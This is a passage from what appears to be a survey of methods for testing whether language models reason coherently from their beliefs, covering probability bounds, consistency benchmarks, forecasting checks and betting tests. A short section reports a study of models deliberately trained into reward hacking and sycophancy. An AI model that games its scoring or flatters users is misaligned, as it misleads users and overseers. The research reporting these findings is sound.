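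The model's own randomness adds to the uncertainty. As *evalci* (2026) notes, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times helps, but each repeat helps less than the last. In an example of Miller's, in which item difficulty is spread evenly, asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items. After a few repeats, writing new items makes more sense.

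Miller advises against turning down the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, because this changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the variance between items. Lowering the temperature also doesn't remove all the randomness. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models on 6,596 versions of school mathematics questions, always taking the most likely token, and 1.2% to 2.3% of the results changed between two identical runs.

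To compare two models, the tester should give them the same items and analyse the difference between their scores on each item. Some items are easy or hard for both models, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation.

### Scoring probabilities instead of choices

Scoring each plan as a hit or a miss discards information about how sure the model is. The alternative is to ask for probabilities and check whether they fit together. The probability of q has two parts, one for the case where p is true and one for the case where it is false:

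P(q) = P(p) × P(q | p) + (1 − P(p)) × P(q | not p).

If the tester hasn't asked about q on the supposition that p is false, the last probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest coherent value of P(q), and setting it to 1 gives the highest:

P(p) × P(q | p) ≤ P(q) ≤ P(p) × P(q | p) + 1 − P(p).

When P(p) and P(q | p) are both 0.9, the lower bound on P(q) is 0.81, as in the premise check, and the upper bound is 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.91. A model that puts q at 0.6 is therefore incoherent because that is too low given its probabilities for the premises, and 0.97 is incoherent because it is too high. Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio prove in *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens* (2017) that the same bounds hold when p is itself a conditional, such as "if the Louvre is keeping its usual hours, it is closed on Tuesdays".

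The width of the range is 1 − P(p), so a model that is 50% sure of p could fall within it half the time by picking numbers at random. If the tester has also asked for P(q | not p), the range shrinks to a single value. If P(q | not p) is 0.3, for example, P(q) should be 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

These bounds assume that the model's figure for the conditional is a probability of q given p. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* (Evans, Thompson and Over, 2015) also uses a looser rule that works for both this reading of "if" and the textbook one. A statement's uncertainty is one minus its probability, and the uncertainty of q should be no more than the sum of the two premises' uncertainties. If both premises have a probability of 0.9, the uncertainty of q should be at most 0.2, so its probability should be at least 0.8.

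Evans and colleagues tried both standards on 46 students, using 48 conditionals about current affairs, including one that linked wider use of sunscreen to a fall in skin cancer. One group rated the conditionals and their parts separately, in random order. The other group saw them as arguments, with premises and conclusion together. Across modus ponens and three other forms of inference, ratings of the conclusions fell in the coherent range 51% of the time in the first group and 62% in the second.

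Random numbers would also have hit many of those ranges, so Evans and colleagues subtracted the hit rate expected by chance. The first group scored only 1.6 percentage points above chance and the second 9.1 points above. People, at least, made much better use of premises in front of them. The subtraction serves the same purpose as the baseline rate, and the two layouts resemble a target context and a ceiling condition.

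The tester can get a language model's P(q) by asking it how likely the Leonardo enthusiast is to see the *Mona Lisa* that Tuesday. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) describes another method, which calculates the probability the model assigns to the words of a sentence. That probability depends strongly on the sentence's length, so it is hard to use with the bounds above.

To make consistency checks informative, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, kept only questions where the true probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9 and where the answer depended noticeably on the hidden fact that the model had to infer. If the probability of q is close to 0 or 1 whatever the model believes about p, the model's probabilities will be consistent almost automatically.

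### What noise alone can produce

A model can look illogical without ever making a bad inference. Suppose it believes p, the conditional and q, so that its settled answer to all three questions is yes. But each answer flips to no 5% of the time, independently of the others. The pattern yes, yes, no then has a probability of

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045.

About 4.5% of such triads will appear to violate modus ponens, or 18 in every 400.

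The normalized score already allows for some of this noise, because the noise also lowers the ceiling. A perfect reasoner with a 5% flip rate would score 95%, so the ceiling is 95%. But a tester who wants to study particular failures needs more than a single miss to identify one. Asking each item five times and requiring at least three misses would cut false alarms to about 0.1% of items.

Flip rates vary between questions and between models. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) shows Claude Sonnet 4 switching between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, one of the most variable in the dataset. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that strong models almost always gave the same answer when a yes-or-no question was rephrased, while weaker ones came closer to an even split. An average flip rate of 5% could therefore mean that a model answers 90% of items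 consistently but has no settled answer to the other 10% and picks between two options at random. Requiring three misses out of five would still flag about half of those random items, or 5% of the total.

A model can also give stable answers and still contradict itself. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) compared models' answers when asked which of several options were correct with their answers when asked which were incorrect. Some models, including Llama-3, often contradicted themselves even though their answers varied little between runs or wordings.

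Potash separates noise from persistent incoherence by asking the same questions in three wordings. For each wording of an item, it calculates the gap between the probability the model gives a claim directly and the probability implied by the model's other answers. It treats gaps that scatter around zero as noise and gaps that stay on one side of zero as persistent incoherence. Potash then squares the average of the three gaps and subtracts a third of the variance between wordings to correct for the noise left in the average.

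The correction can change the conclusion about a model. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 on a log-odds scale, or about six percentage points for probabilities near 50%. After the correction, GLM's persistent gap was 0.11, with an interval that included zero, and Gemini's was 0.28, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Averaging several answers would therefore help much more with GLM than with Gemini.

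Paleka and colleagues instead tolerate small errors. They treat a model's probabilities as prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. They count a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. If a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the profit is about 0.01, whereas probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 yield only 0.0001. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of one by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but they yield about 0.06 because the formula penalizes errors more heavily near certainty.

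Noise can distort an estimate in ways that collecting more samples won't correct. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) describes theories on which people estimate a probability by drawing mental samples, with noise or prior expectations distorting the result. Counting a model's yes answers can produce a similar distortion. If 5% of its yes answers and 5% of its no answers flip, a true yes rate of 90% appears as 86%, and one of 10% appears as 14%.

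### When a miss is reasonable

A model that persistently misses an implied answer may not be making a mistake. Under modus ponens, q is true if p and "if p then q" are both true, but Harman (1984) argues in *Logic and Reasoning* that this is not a rule about what to believe. Someone who believes both premises and notices that they imply something absurd may do better to drop a premise than to accept q. For example, a model might believe that a palace dates from 1650, and that if so, its architect designed it at the age of nine. Once it considers the architect's age, it should probably doubt the date.

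The museum item could go wrong in the same way if the user added, "My sister saw the *Mona Lisa* last Tuesday." This is evidence against p, and a model that includes the Louvre may have concluded that the opening hours have changed. The tester can check this by asking about p in a copy of the conversation, at the point where the model produced the plan. If the model now denies p, it has revised a belief, so the item doesn't show that it failed to use one.

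The scoring shouldn't require the model to give up a particular belief when its beliefs conflict. According to *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), philosophers have proposed many standards for choosing between conflicting beliefs but have not agreed on one. A weaker requirement avoids the need for such a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Normative Status of Logic* distinguishes "if you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion" from principles that only rule out a combination of attitudes. Under a principle of the second kind, the model shouldn't believe both premises while rejecting the conclusion, but it can resolve the conflict by changing its mind about any of the three.

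Everyday conditionals also have exceptions. Practically everyone accepts modus ponens in its simple form, as *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* notes. But Byrne told one group both that a woman would study late if she had an essay to write and that she would study late if the library stayed open. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) reports that when this group was told she had an essay to write, only 38% concluded that she would study late. The second conditional had presumably reminded the others that the library might be shut. Declining to draw the conclusion was sensible, although it would be marked wrong on a strict logic test.

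Everyday "if" statements have exceptions, which some accounts of what models should infer overlook. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) presents it as a strict rule that "if the match is struck, it will light" implies "if the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". The inference is valid on the textbook reading of "if", but a model that applied it to real matches would reason worse about them. A tester should keep such exceptions out of the target context. If the Leonardo enthusiast mentions an invitation to a private Tuesday tour, the ordinary rule about closed museums no longer determines whether the enthusiast can visit.

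Uncertainty also accumulates when an inference has many steps. If a conclusion depends on five claims, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. A model's uncertainty about the conclusion may therefore be justified by the evidence. The tester should use one-step items, or apply the probability bounds to longer chains.

The same arithmetic underlies the preface paradox, which both Harman and the encyclopedia entry use to argue that inconsistency can be rational. A careful author believes every claim in a book but also believes the book contains an error. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5%. The author's beliefs can't all be true, yet abandoning any particular claim would be unreasonable. A tester who pools hundreds of a model's beliefs and looks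 for contradictions will therefore find some that a sensible reasoner wouldn't need to fix.

Harman also objects that nobody should draw every consequence of their beliefs, because most are trivial and storing them would fill a finite mind with clutter. The encyclopedia entry adds that some consequences are out of reach, as when the shortest proof has more steps than the visible universe has protons. Neither reason applies to the museum item, in which q follows in one step and determines whether the plan works. Harman allows that people implicitly believe the obvious consequences of their explicit beliefs. A model likewise needn't have stored q in advance, so long as it takes q into account when asked for a Tuesday plan.

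*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether coherence is a fair demand. Developers train models on text by many people who disagree, so a model that captured this text accurately would have incoherent beliefs. This is a reason not to call such a model irrational, but it doesn't make the use rate less informative. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, distinguishes rules that guide a reasoner, standards that outsiders use to evaluate reasoning, and judgements of praise or blame. The use rate is an outsider's standard, so a user can use it to judge how far to rely on the model's plans without implying that the model broke a rule it ought to have followed.

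If the tester excuses some misses, the same criteria must apply to every version of an item. Removing awkward items from U but leaving them in C would raise the score without any change in the model. It is safest for reviewers to judge the items before they see any answers, and to drop a faulty item together with its controls. If the tester discovers revisions of p only afterwards, they should count them separately and report the score both with and without them.

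## Testing with related questions

The simplest target context is another question. Once a model has affirmed both premises of the museum item, the tester can open a new conversation and ask, "Can visitors see the *Mona Lisa* on a Tuesday?" A yes contradicts what the model has already affirmed. Many consistency tests use questions like this because they are easy to write and a program can score the answers. They are also easier for the model than planning a day in Paris, because the question itself brings up q, so a model could pass all of them and still schedule a tourist's Louvre visit for a Tuesday.

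### Stored answers and solvers

The approach goes back to two systems built around much smaller models. BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues published in 2021, stored a model's yes-or-no answers to simple questions, such as whether a swallow is a bird and whether it has gills. It also held a list of constraints, such as "if it's a bird, it doesn't have gills". A program called a solver then flipped some of the stored answers, aiming to break as few constraints as possible while overruling the model as little as possible. ConCoRD, by Eric Mitchell and colleagues (2022), replaced the fixed list with a second model that judged which answers supported or contradicted each other.

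*LogicVault* describes a newer system with the same parts. It translates each reply into formal logic and checks it against all the model's earlier replies. If it finds a contradiction, it gives the model the smallest set of conflicting statements and prompts it to try again. A separate module handles cases where the world has changed and the old answer needs replacing, such as when a museum changes its closing day.

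### Sets of linked questions

Recent work mostly measures contradictions first and then repairs them. ConsistencyBench, the benchmark in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, has 493 sets of logically linked questions (1,904 questions in total) across six categories of formal and everyday reasoning. The eighteen models tested include GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B. GPT-4.1 did best, answering 83.0% of individual questions correctly, but its answers were consistent on only 46.7% of the sets. Across all the models, accuracy on individual questions was 36 to 57 percentage points higher than the share of consistent sets.

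Much of that gap arises because a model must answer every question in a set correctly. The sets average 3.9 questions, and a model that gets each question right 83% of the time, with independent errors, will get all of a typical set right about 0.83^3.9 ≈ 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 was therefore about as consistent as it would have been if it had answered linked questions independently. This still counts against the idea that the model has a web of belief. If its answers were connected, its errors would cluster, with whole sets right or whole sets wrong in a coherent way, and the score would be well above 48%.

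Models often affirmed a conditional but denied its contrapositive, which swaps the two halves and negates both. They also accepted every step in a chain of conditionals but rejected the conclusion. Rejecting the conclusion is hard to justify when the conditionals have no exceptions. Denying the contrapositive can be reasonable in everyday cases, because contraposition only works for conditionals without exceptions. For example, if someone is inside the Louvre, they probably don't work there, but it doesn't follow that if someone works at the Louvre, they are probably somewhere else.

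It is also a bit odd that GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, beat GPT-5.2 and o3. Perhaps the stronger models accounted for exceptions that the answer key ignores, or perhaps they couldn't reason before answering on this test. Either would make 46.7% a poor measure of what current models can do.

ECF-Bench, from *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models*, comes closest to measuring a use rate. It tests whether a model affirms a set of premises in separate queries and then denies a conclusion that logically follows from them. Its 3,200 items cover simple propositional logic, classifications (such as kinds of animal) and longer chains, and a solver certified the right answers. The seven models tested failed between 17% and 58% of the time, depending on the length and structure of the inference. Written reasoning reduced the failures but did not eliminate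 them.

Aggregating repeated answers and restating the premises just before asking about the conclusion cut GPT-4's failures from 18.7% to 9.1%. Aggregation removes noise, and restating the premises turns the item into the ceiling condition, so noise or absent premises could explain about half of the failures. The remaining failures probably reflect trouble with the inference or with the item itself.

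Differences in wording can also produce apparent contradictions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with 350 families of questions, each rewritten by a single logical operation such as contraposition or double negation. Some versions only switch a sentence from active to passive. If a model's answer changes there too, the problem is the wording rather than the logic. Even with this control, some models were more accurate than they were consistent.

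Changes outside the question can also make a model contradict itself. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* compared linked questions asked under the same configuration with linked questions asked under different ones. Changing the configuration roughly doubled the rate of contradictions in four models. The worst pairs involved abduction, which is inference to the best explanation, such as working out why a friend couldn't get into a museum. Chain of thought reduced contradictions in deductive pairs but increased them in abductive ones. This fits Smolin's finding that the probability a model gives depends heavily on the reasoning it happens to write, since most events have several plausible explanations and a model can reach a different one each time.

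Some reasoning models can recognise a contradiction when they see all of it. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about where places were in an invented geography, and asked them either to work out how two places were related or to point out the inconsistency. Over 380 trials, o4-mini pointed it out 99% of the time, o1-mini 91%, DeepSeek-R1 58% and GPT-4o 15%. When a tester asks related questions in separate conversations, however, the model never sees its answers together.

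The difficulty of the task matters at least as much, so a consistency score means very little without a description of the test that produced it. According to *LogiConBench* (2026), the best models already exceeded 95% on earlier tests of logical consistency. In its own hardest task, models must find the consistent ways of labelling a list of propositions true or false. The best of 14 models gave a fully correct answer only 34% of the time.

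### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The same arithmetic applies to questions that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 short problems, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. Among 18 models, the best five answered 96% to 98% of problems correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once in four attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. The weakest model scored 80 points lower on the strict measure than on the lenient one.

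If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time, so a drop of this size is unsurprising. Random errors alone will also make some sets of answers about p, "if p then q" and q look contradictory.

There are two reasons not to conclude much more from these numbers. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting problem only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the exam overstates how often models fail simple questions in general. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and an error such as miscounting the mugs in a picture doesn't show whether a model uses what it believes.

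### Consistency without an answer key

Tsujimura and colleagues object that benchmarks with right answers partly measure ability. True statements never contradict one another, so a model that answers every question correctly will be perfectly consistent even if it treats each question in isolation.

Their own multiple-choice test measures whether a model's belief stays the same as a conversation gets longer. Every option is correct, so a change of answer can't be an improvement. With an ordinary question, a model might start with a wrong answer, work through the problem and finish with the right one, and it would make no sense to penalise that change.

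Suppose a model has to choose between Wednesday, Thursday, Friday and Saturday for a visit to the Louvre. The museum is open on all four days, so knowing more about Paris gives the model no reason to prefer one. If it chooses Friday and later acts as though it had chosen Thursday, the switch can't be a correction. The format also lets Tsujimura and colleagues distinguish such switches from reasoning errors and from biases towards particular options.

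Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text improved consistency, which seems plausible because a program or proof fails if a definition changes halfway through. But the same training also increased logical failures. Keeping a commitment and reasoning correctly from it may be separate skills, and the use rate depends on both.

### Linked forecasts

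Questions about the future also have no answer key until the events happen. Paleka and colleagues tested whether forecasts from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview followed ten rules of probability. For five of the rules, the table shows the share of question sets on which o1-mini broke the rule badly enough to guarantee a trader a profit of 0.01. One group of questions came from prediction markets and the other from news articles.

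| Check | What the rule requires | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same probability for two wordings of p | 56% | 53% |
| Negation | P(p) + P(not p) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Consequence | P(p) ≤ P(q) when p implies q | 27% | 18% |
| Conditional | P(p) × P(q given p) = P(p and q) | 41% | 66% |
| Expected evidence | P(p) equals the average of its values given q and given not q, weighted by how likely each is | 47% | 45% |

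The differences in o1-mini's failure rates may not reflect how well it handles negation and consequences. It failed the paraphrase check about as often as the negation check, even though rewording a question requires no inference, so most of the negation failures could come from general instability in its answers. The consequence check is easy to pass because it only requires one probability to be no larger than another. If a model gives p 20% and q 60%, both can change a lot before the check fails.

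More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Violations of the conditional check correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on news questions the forecasters that respected negation better were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The individual correlations are unreliable because there were so few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues also point out that better models may simply be better at both consistency and accuracy.

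*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes a later, larger test that makes it easier to tell consistency from accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about stock returns. In the basic version, each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and gave probabilities for 14 overlapping ranges for the next day's return, answering each question in a fresh session. In one bad case, a model gave two adjacent ranges 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%.

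Andrews and Sarkar calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee per unit staked. To make the whole set of forecasts coherent, at least one probability has to move by this amount, and none has to move by more. In the example, the amount is about 0.011. Subtracting 1.1 percentage points from the probability of the combined range and adding 1.1 to each of the others makes the figures agree.

The open model GPT-OSS-120B needed an average adjustment of only about 0.2 percentage points, while Mistral Small 3.2 needed about 20. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models were usually more accurate. Perfectly coherent beliefs can still be completely inaccurate, as when someone is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

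Changing the prompt greatly affected coherence even when the questions stayed the same. Giving GPT-OSS-120B a list of how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but instructing it to count those returns and then apply judgement made it much less so. Adding a relevant news headline also reduced coherence, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence about tenfold. Target contexts contain many such details. For example, a user who wants a plan for a day out in Paris might mention loving Leonardo, and a model may use its beliefs less consistently there than in answering a bare question.

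### Updating on new evidence

A coherent model should also respond correctly when it learns something. The first version of Pal and colleagues' betting study, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested this with patient records from a dataset on diabetes. The researchers gave a model some of a patient's measurements and obtained a probability of diabetes, the prior. They then revealed the remaining measurements in a second turn and obtained a new probability, the posterior. They also obtained the model's estimates of how likely those remaining measurements were if the patient had diabetes and if the patient didn't. With a prior of P, and with L₁ and L₀ for the two likelihoods, Bayes' rule says the posterior should be

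L₁ × P / (L₁ × P + L₀ × (1 − P)).

For example, suppose a model gives a patient a 30% prior probability of diabetes, and says the new measurements have a probability of 40% in someone with diabetes and 10% in someone without it. Its posterior should be 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.07) ≈ 63%. If it answers 90%, it has updated too far given its own estimates, whether or not the patient has diabetes.

For all seven models, the stated posterior differed substantially from the implied one. The average squared gap was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to about 24 percentage points. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.25 for Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the worst at about 50 points. The paper's abstract gives a maximum average difference of 30%, which can be consistent with these figures because squaring gives extra weight to large gaps. For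 every model except GPT-4o, the posterior also predicted the real diagnosis less well than the prior, so the model would have done better to ignore the extra measurements.

It is less clear that the models were bad at updating. Pal and colleagues read the probabilities from a single output token, T or F, because the models often refused to state a number. These probabilities shift with the surrounding text, and the posterior came from a longer conversation than the prior. The likelihoods may also be poor. Few doctors could say how probable a particular combination of blood glucose, age and weight is in a patient with diabetes, and if the model guesses badly, the implied posterior will be wrong too. The mismatch is real, but it could come from any of the four numbers in the comparison. The models also could not reason in writing, and the newest date from 2025.

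A related test, which needs no likelihoods, checks whether the average of a forecaster's later probabilities equals its current one. The two should match, because if you can predict that you'll be more confident tomorrow, you should be more confident today. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that language models break this rule and used further training to reduce the violations.

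### Whether consistency makes answers truer

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Suppose a model says that the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays and that visitors can see the *Mona Lisa* there on a Tuesday. Changing either answer would make the two consistent, but the Louvre is in fact closed on Tuesdays, so changing the first would make both answers false.

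There is still a mathematical argument for repairing incoherent probabilities. For any incoherent set, some coherent set has a better average Brier score whatever the outcome. Suppose a model gives a bill a 90% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing. The nearest coherent pair is 70% and 30%. Switching to it lowers the average squared error from 0.13 to 0.09 if the bill passes, and from 0.53 to 0.49 if it doesn't.

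But the guarantee covers only the average of the set, not the forecast for the original question. If the bill passes, 90% was a better forecast than 70%. This may help explain the results Paleka and colleagues got from a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini a question along with related ones, adjusted the answers until they were consistent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. It became more consistent on the rules they had enforced, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on the other rules. They note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the paraphrase, negation and expected evidence checks.

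Repairing yes-or-no answers also improves consistency more than accuracy. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) used a solver to find and fix clashes in 390 groups of related queries. Its score for consistency across a group rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while the accuracy of individual answers stayed about the same. ConsistencyBench's own repair method, Consistency-Guided Decoding, needs no training. It finds clashes with a program that judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, then repairs the model's answers. Across 17 models, this raised set-level consistency by an average of 6.6 points, and by 19.7 for GPT-4o, but raised accuracy by only 2.8.

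The most convincing gain in accuracy comes from a method that also uses evidence. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 search the news and forecast clusters of related events. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts in a cluster and the reasoning behind them, and to revise the forecasts jointly. On 1,587 later questions, this improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut consistency violations by 82% to 90%.

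In Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, removing inconsistencies did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking an untrained model to reconcile them also removed every violation but made the score 4.0% worse. Averaging ten separate forecasts of the same event, without trying to make them consistent, improved it by 6.6%. When Yuan and colleagues withheld GPT-5.1's reasoning from their own method, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning evidently helped the smaller model decide which of the conflicting forecasts to trust. The training also rewarded accuracy directly, so the result doesn't show that pursuing consistency alone would have worked.

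Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models to be consistent. They argue that standard training judges each response in isolation, so it can't penalise conflicting responses. They would add a score for how well the answers to related inputs fit together. They acknowledge that a model could score well by being too vague to contradict itself, so they would combine the new score with ordinary training for helpfulness and specificity.

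*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tried training of this kind, penalising probabilities that a trader could exploit. The incoherence disappeared and accuracy on facts rose. But the training also included a second term that supplied the correct probability for each statement's negation, and in an experiment with that term alone, it accounted for a meaningful share of the improvement on negation. According to the paper, larger models can also look more coherent partly because they give extreme probabilities to everything.

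Consistency training can also suppress changes of mind that a model ought to make. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four methods to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each method trains a model to give the same answer whether or not the user adds a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of correct hints by about as much, including on questions that the models got wrong without help. In training, the hint came before the answer options, and the effect faded when it came after them.

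Whether consistency training removes an error seems to depend on how stable the error was to begin with. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits. The training weakened some brittle habits, including reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but it strengthened sycophancy. A model that agrees with every user is consistently following a simple rule, so training that rewards uniform behaviour does not penalise it.

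Training a model for accuracy can also make it somewhat more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reran Paleka and colleagues' checks on the small model Qwen3-8B before and after training it to forecast. Violations fell by 15% overall and by 67% on the consequence check, but rose on the negation check. The training did not include any of these checks.

A developer may train a model on the same relations that the test measures. The model's answers to linked questions will then agree, but it may still plan a visit to the Louvre for a Tuesday after saying that the museum is closed on Tuesdays. The tester should use relations and settings that the training didn't cover, and report accuracy on the same items before and after training. Some items should also give the model a good reason to change its answer, because otherwise a model that never changes its answers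 would get a perfect score.

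## Testing with actions and applied rules

Actions are harder to score than answers to related questions because whether an action fits a belief also depends on what the agent wants. Someone who expects rain and leaves the umbrella at home may not mind getting wet. Many action tests therefore give the model a goal, such as making money, and check whether its choices serve that goal given its stated beliefs.

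### Betting against a forecast

Pal and colleagues ran three such tests on the seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they used in their coin-toss and diabetes tests. In the betting test, they used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They obtained each model's probability for each event, from a stated number or from token probabilities. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet up to $100.

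The right side of a bet depends on the price. A model that gives an event 60% should bet against it if the market's figure is 80%. If the model values every dollar equally, it should stake the full $100 on the favourable side. If it has a logarithmic utility function, under which each extra dollar matters less, the best stake follows the Kelly formula. For a belief b above the market's probability m, the share of its money to bet on "yes" is

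(b − m) / (1 − m).

With b at 55.4% and m at 45.4%, that is 18.3%, or $18.30.

At most 79% of a model's bets in any setting were on the side its own probability favoured. Choosing sides at random would match about half the time, and the GPT models did worse than that. Under the logarithmic function, most models' bets were further from the ideal than a bet of zero would have been. But every model except Gemma had bet on the right side in all the coin tosses, so most could handle a simple bet.

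In the coin toss, how much the model bet is less informative than which side it bet on, because the logarithmic version of the prompt contained a mistaken example. The example set the bet on "no" at $13.30 when the model gives an event a 15% chance and the market gives it 25%, but the Kelly formula gives $40.

### Whether the odds changed the models' minds

The models saw the market's probability only when they bet. At least 100 people had forecast each question, so a sensible forecaster might well move towards the market's figure. Moving part of the way can explain a smaller bet, but not a bet on the other side or a logarithmic bet that is worse than no bet under the original forecast. For example, a model that starts at 70%, sees a market probability of 45%, and moves halfway, to 57.5%, should still bet on "yes" but stake about $23 instead of $45.

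If a model fully adopts the market's figure, neither side of the bet is better by its own estimate. Because the prompt required a bet, its choice would be arbitrary and would match its earlier forecast about half the time. This could explain a match rate near 50%, but not one well below it.

The prompt may have contributed. Pal and colleagues' sample prompt for this test has one worked example, in which someone whose estimate is ten points above the market's bets "yes". A model that imitated the example by betting "yes" would choose the wrong side whenever its forecast was below the market's. The prompt also told the model to form an estimate before betting, and a new estimate can differ from an earlier one even without new evidence. The sides that models chose under the two utility functions had a correlation of around 90%, so the bets weren't random. But either a stable new estimate or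 a habit of betting "yes" would produce that agreement.

To find out whether a model revised its belief after seeing the odds, a tester could copy the conversation at that point, ask for the probability again in the copy, and check whether the bet fits the new figure.

### Searching and backing down

In the second test, Pal and colleagues asked the model 400 trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognised as Christian in 1592. They measured the model's confidence in each answer, then asked each question again in a separate conversation and offered a search tool. They told the model that the tool was reliable and it should search only if unsure.

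"Unsure" is vague, so they didn't choose a confidence level below which a model ought to search. They required only that it search less often as its confidence rises. To score this, they sorted the questions by confidence into ten equal groups and calculated how often the model answered without searching in each. They then ranked the groups by confidence and by that rate, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

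ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of groups and d is the difference between a group's two ranks. Identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score −1. If two neighbouring groups out of ten swap places, Σd² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/990 ≈ 0.99.

Most scores were positive but well below 1. The scores for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities were close to zero. Some models answered without searching even when their measured confidence was near zero.

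The score ignores how large the differences are. A model could search for 3% of the answers in its least certain group, and slightly fewer in each later group, and score a perfect 1 although it almost never looks anything up. The score is also noisy because each group contains only 40 questions, so a rate of 90% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Ten groups in random order would score above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in twenty.

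The third test applied the same score to how often a model kept its answer after a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* applies a similar standard, under which a model may be stubborn or deferential overall but shouldn't back down more often when it is more confident. Across questions on general facts, graduate science, school mathematics and computer code, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44.

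These scores depend heavily on the measure of confidence. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 with confidence based on repeated sampling and −0.89 with token probabilities. The second score seems to reflect Llama's token probabilities more than its readiness to back down.

Pal and colleagues also checked whether better models were more consistent. Across eight combinations of test and elicitation method, the correlation between consistency and task performance averaged 0.51. They also looked at calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The correlation between consistency and calibration averaged only 0.17, and single results ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. They concluded that consistency between beliefs and actions is largely separate from calibration. That may be right, but with seven models, a correlation as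 strong as 0.7 arises by chance almost one time in ten.

Readings of a model's internal activity may not capture the beliefs that guide its actions. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a gap between beliefs and actions even for beliefs that models have put into words, so poor readings can't fully explain the gap.

### Newer models

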